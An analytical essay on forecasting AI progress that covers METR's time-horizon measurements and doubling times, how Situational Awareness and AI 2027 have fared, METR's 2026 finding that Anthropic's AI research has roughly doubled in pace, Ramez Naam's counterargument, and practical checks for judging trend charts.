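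METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains the method. The researchers collect software and reasoning tasks and record how long people with relevant expertise take to do them. They then run an AI model on the same tasks and fit a logistic curve in which the model's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. In the first study, the models of the time almost always succeeded on tasks that take people under four minutes and rarely succeeded on tasks that take people more than about four hours.

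A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take people. A model with an eight-hour horizon might finish an eight-hour task in minutes. In one example from Understanding AI, programmers took about eight hours to speed up a program for testing trades by rewriting parts of it to run on a GPU. GPT-2 had a horizon of about two seconds. GPT-5's was around three hours, or 5,400 times as long.

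In January 2026, METR (2026) published doubling times for three periods. The last column applies each to a 12-hour horizon, about what METR measured for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

| Data since | Doubling time | Growth in a year | 12-hour horizon after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6× | about 43 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× | about 83 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17× | about 200 hours |

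The first and last rows differ by a factor of nearly five, or about one working week versus five. After two years, they give about 160 hours and 3,500 hours, and the larger figure is nearly two years of full-time work. All three slopes come from one organisation's data and differ only because the trend lines start at different points.

METR's update also showed how much the slope depends on the tasks. METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer, and then retested 14 of its 33 models. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mainly because of new estimates for old models. The estimated horizon fell 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose 55% for GPT-5. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR reused its earlier figures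 for the three oldest models instead of retesting them.

In March 2026 METR corrected its statistical model, lowering the time horizons of recent AI models by up to 20%. At a doubling time of 131 days, a 20% cut delays the trend by about six weeks. The correction evidently had little effect on the slope. The writer Dror Poleg, who charts METR's data up to April 2026, gives fitted doubling times of about 188 days over the whole period and 129 days since 2023.

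A more serious problem is that the test is running out of hard tasks. METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it had when it measured Claude Mythos Preview, so it reported that model's result only as "at least 16 hours". The January set had 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. Starting from 12 hours, the fast slope passes 16 hours after about 37 days and the slow one after 81, so the measurements became unreliable just when they would have begun to show which slope was right.

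METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. The title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". New tasks let METR extend the graph, but judging by the January update, they can also change its slope.

Choosing a window therefore requires a judgment about what caused the trend. Companies have adopted reinforcement learning on a large scale since 2024. If it keeps producing gains, the 89-day slope is the better guide. If it was one S-curve among several, the long average is safer for a forecast several years ahead because it also includes periods of slower progress.

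### Two extrapolations checked against events

Two widely read documents extrapolated such trends to the point where AI does AI research, and enough time has passed to check some of the predictions in each.

In *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner measured progress in orders of magnitude of "effective compute", the compute in a training run multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, he estimated 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude from compute and 1 to 2 from algorithms. He compared the change in ability to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-school student. He expected another 3 to 6 orders of magnitude by the end of 2027, with a best guess of about 5, plus gains from what he called unhobbling, such as giving models tools and letting them reason for longer. He thought it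 quite plausible that by 2027 models would be able to do the work of an AI researcher.

His estimate of how fast inputs would grow has held up well. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released 28 months after GPT-4, used about 1.4 orders of magnitude more training compute. Algorithmic progress, at the central estimate of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, adds about 0.9, for a total of 2.3. Steady growth to 5 orders of magnitude by the end of 2027 required about 2.5 by Grok 4's release. The match is partly luck, because uncertainty in the algorithmic estimate alone allows a total from 1.6 to 3.3. He was also right to expect large gains from reasoning and tools.

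He seems to have put too much weight on the size of the largest training run. Anthropic reached the frontier in 2026 with runs that mostly used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, under a fifth of what Grok 4 used. The other half of his argument converts orders of magnitude into school years. It is harder to check because nobody knows how many orders of magnitude separate a student from a researcher. His 2027 deadline has also not passed. According to METR, as of October 2026 AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

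*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario from April 2025, is unusually easy to grade because it gave figures month by month. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the project's own review from February 2026, found that the quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were roughly on schedule. The scenario had its first superhuman programmer in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, reaching this milestone would take about 35 months, until the spring of 2028.

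One of the scenario's missed forecasts was that AI agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. They fell short partly because the benchmark's faulty tests put that score almost out of reach, so a forecaster who treated the shortfall as evidence of slower progress would have been somewhat misled.

By the autumn, the authors' grade looked out of date. In the scenario, AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress at the leading company by about the end of 2026. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's overall pace had about doubled. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz judged this several months ahead of the scenario. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) The February verdict was based on benchmarks and company figures and the November one on an estimate of research speed, so the pace of progress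 may not have changed as sharply as they suggest.

In the scenario, each doubling of the time horizon also takes less time than the one before. This makes the forecast date extremely sensitive to the rate at which doublings speed up, which nobody can measure well. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 15% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into 4/0.15, or about 27 months. If each takes 5% less time, they need 80 months. But the first four doublings take about 13 months at the faster rate and 15 at the slower one, so a year of data might not be enough to distinguish the two rates.

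### Whether AI's help with research is a new driver

Forecasters who predict that each doubling will take less time than the last need to explain why. They usually argue that AI is becoming good enough to speed up AI research, which then produces better AI.

Progress on public models has clearly sped up once, around the time reasoning models arrived, which was too early for this explanation to account for it. Epoch AI found that the best score on the ECI rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. Its September 2026 figures still gave about 14 points a year, so the pace has been steady since.

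Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from mid-August to late October 2026. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute and algorithmic efficiency, records of code written, and staff surveys, and they interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

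Their best public evidence is Anthropic's version of the ECI, the index that Kaplan later compared with loss. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It tentatively guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the present acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

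The size of the speed-up depends a good deal on which models are included. Lorica reports that METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Anthropic's catching up may explain part of this, because a company that closes a gap improves faster than the frontier does. On Anthropic's index, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored more than 8 points below OpenAI's o3, which came out two months later. By late 2026, Anthropic's best public model was 3 points ahead of OpenAI's.

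dprkay (2026), a reader of the report, also redrew the graph in *dprkay's Shortform*, with only public models, only the largest models and only the Opus series. dprkay thought a jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, fitted about as well as METR's line. METR's trend is about 29 points a year, which implies roughly 15 a year before October 2025. Over the next year, METR's line would add 29 points, the jump with a steeper slope about 25, and a jump with no change of slope 15. METR's analysis counts against the last of these. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone are consistent with it, but says the unreleased ones are not.

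Outsiders have no good way to check the rest. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this made the work harder to check but said that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would give competitors a road map, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it access and free use of their models. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics doubt that an organisation can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it depends on. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, agreed that the debate needs far more concrete evidence.

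METR gave reasons why its figure might be too high or too low. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which could overstate the real improvement, and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the figure could understate future progress if automating more of the research speeds it up further. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress within 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion and had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the study.

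In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) makes a detailed case against runaway growth. He accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, but argues that the feedback loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. In his view, keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, new ideas get harder to find, and companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down.

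A very simple model shows what is at stake in that number. Suppose that each unit of progress makes AI better at research, and that this brings k further units of progress. Those bring k² more, and so on, and the total is

1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k)

as long as k is below 1. At k = 1, the loop keeps going with no growth in staff or chips, and above 1 it runs away. If the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak, k is 0.1 to 0.2, and AI's help adds 11% to 25% to the progress that would have happened anyway. Lifland and colleagues' reading of the METR study, that AI alone speeds up progress 1.7-fold, implies a k of about 0.4. That is at least double Naam's figure and still well below 1. (Naam's own model is more elaborate, so the comparison is rough.)

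Neither side's argument depends on k staying constant. It would rise if AI did more of the research and fall if the problems got harder. Naam published his essay five weeks before the METR study, and his claim that there was no sign of acceleration now looks weaker, at least for Anthropic. His claim that acceleration is not the same as a runaway loop still holds, because a company can double its pace once and then stay at that pace.

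Naam returned to the subject on 21 November in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares METR's horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He finds that models handle far shorter tasks in real work than METR's graph would suggest, and attributes the gap to benchmarks made of tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong. A constant gap would matter less than it seems to, because even if horizons on real work were 30 times shorter, any given milestone would arrive only about five doublings later, which at 131 days each is less than two years. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing. At an 80% success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's trend would predict.

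Four months is a short window, and internal figures are biased by which tasks employees choose to hand over. Naam also had little data from Anthropic, the company where METR found the acceleration. Still, his evidence concerns work that people needed done, which the METR study mostly could not measure.

### Checks to run on a new chart

To judge whether fast growth will continue, a reader can first ask what is driving it, and whether it is one thing or several. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualised 8-fold rate in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, both fairly steadily. Total growth can speed up even when each company's growth rate is constant, because the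 faster-growing company makes up a rising share of the revenue. If one company grows 3.5-fold a year and the other tenfold, the total grows 4.2-fold when the faster one has a tenth of the revenue and 6.8-fold when it has half. The total approaches tenfold growth only if the faster company keeps up its rate at a much larger size.

Testing a trend also means estimating what its next step would cost. The cost of training frontier models has been rising about 3.5-fold a year, so at the same rate a run that costs $1 billion now would cost about $43 billion in three years. A forecaster who expects the trend to continue has to explain who would pay that much and why. There may be a good answer, since companies have raised enormous sums before. But if there is no plausible funder, growth will slow before the forecast date, however well the trend fits past data.

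A quick test is to compare the length of the record with the length of the forecast. Anthropic's doubled pace was about a year old when METR measured it. By the duration rule, which ignores causes, it had an 80% chance of lasting another three months and a 25% chance of lasting another three years. A stricter test is to fit the line without the most recent points and see how well it predicts them. If dropping two models changes the slope by half, the forecast depends mostly on those two models.

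A trend may also flatten only because results are near the highest value the test can measure. A benchmark with faulty questions has a real maximum below 100%, and METR's January task set could not measure much beyond 16 hours. A result given as "at least" a certain value does not show the trend's slope. A replacement test removes the limit, but points from before and after the switch may not belong on the same trend line.

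Readers most often skip the last check, which is whether the chart measures what matters. Anthropic has published several numbers for how much AI helps its staff, and they differ widely. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. By October, employees who answered informal polls estimated their own speed-up at about 12-fold on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered those answers very weak evidence. The models themselves were improving about twice as fast. Extrapolating lines of code would have produced a very different forecast from extrapolating the index of capabilities.

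Even the index leaves a lot out. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met Epoch AI's standard for employees. METR's November update had a similar result on work that calls for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to study is a large part of research, so a trend on tasks with checkable answers may be a poor guide to when AI could do the whole job.

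Sarma and colleagues suggest that people forecasting when AI will do AI research name in advance the events that would make them reconsider. Their examples are an AI system that completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and a measurement showing that AI does more than half of AI research. Forecasters who expect slow progress and those who expect an explosion in 2027 can both write down what would prove them wrong.
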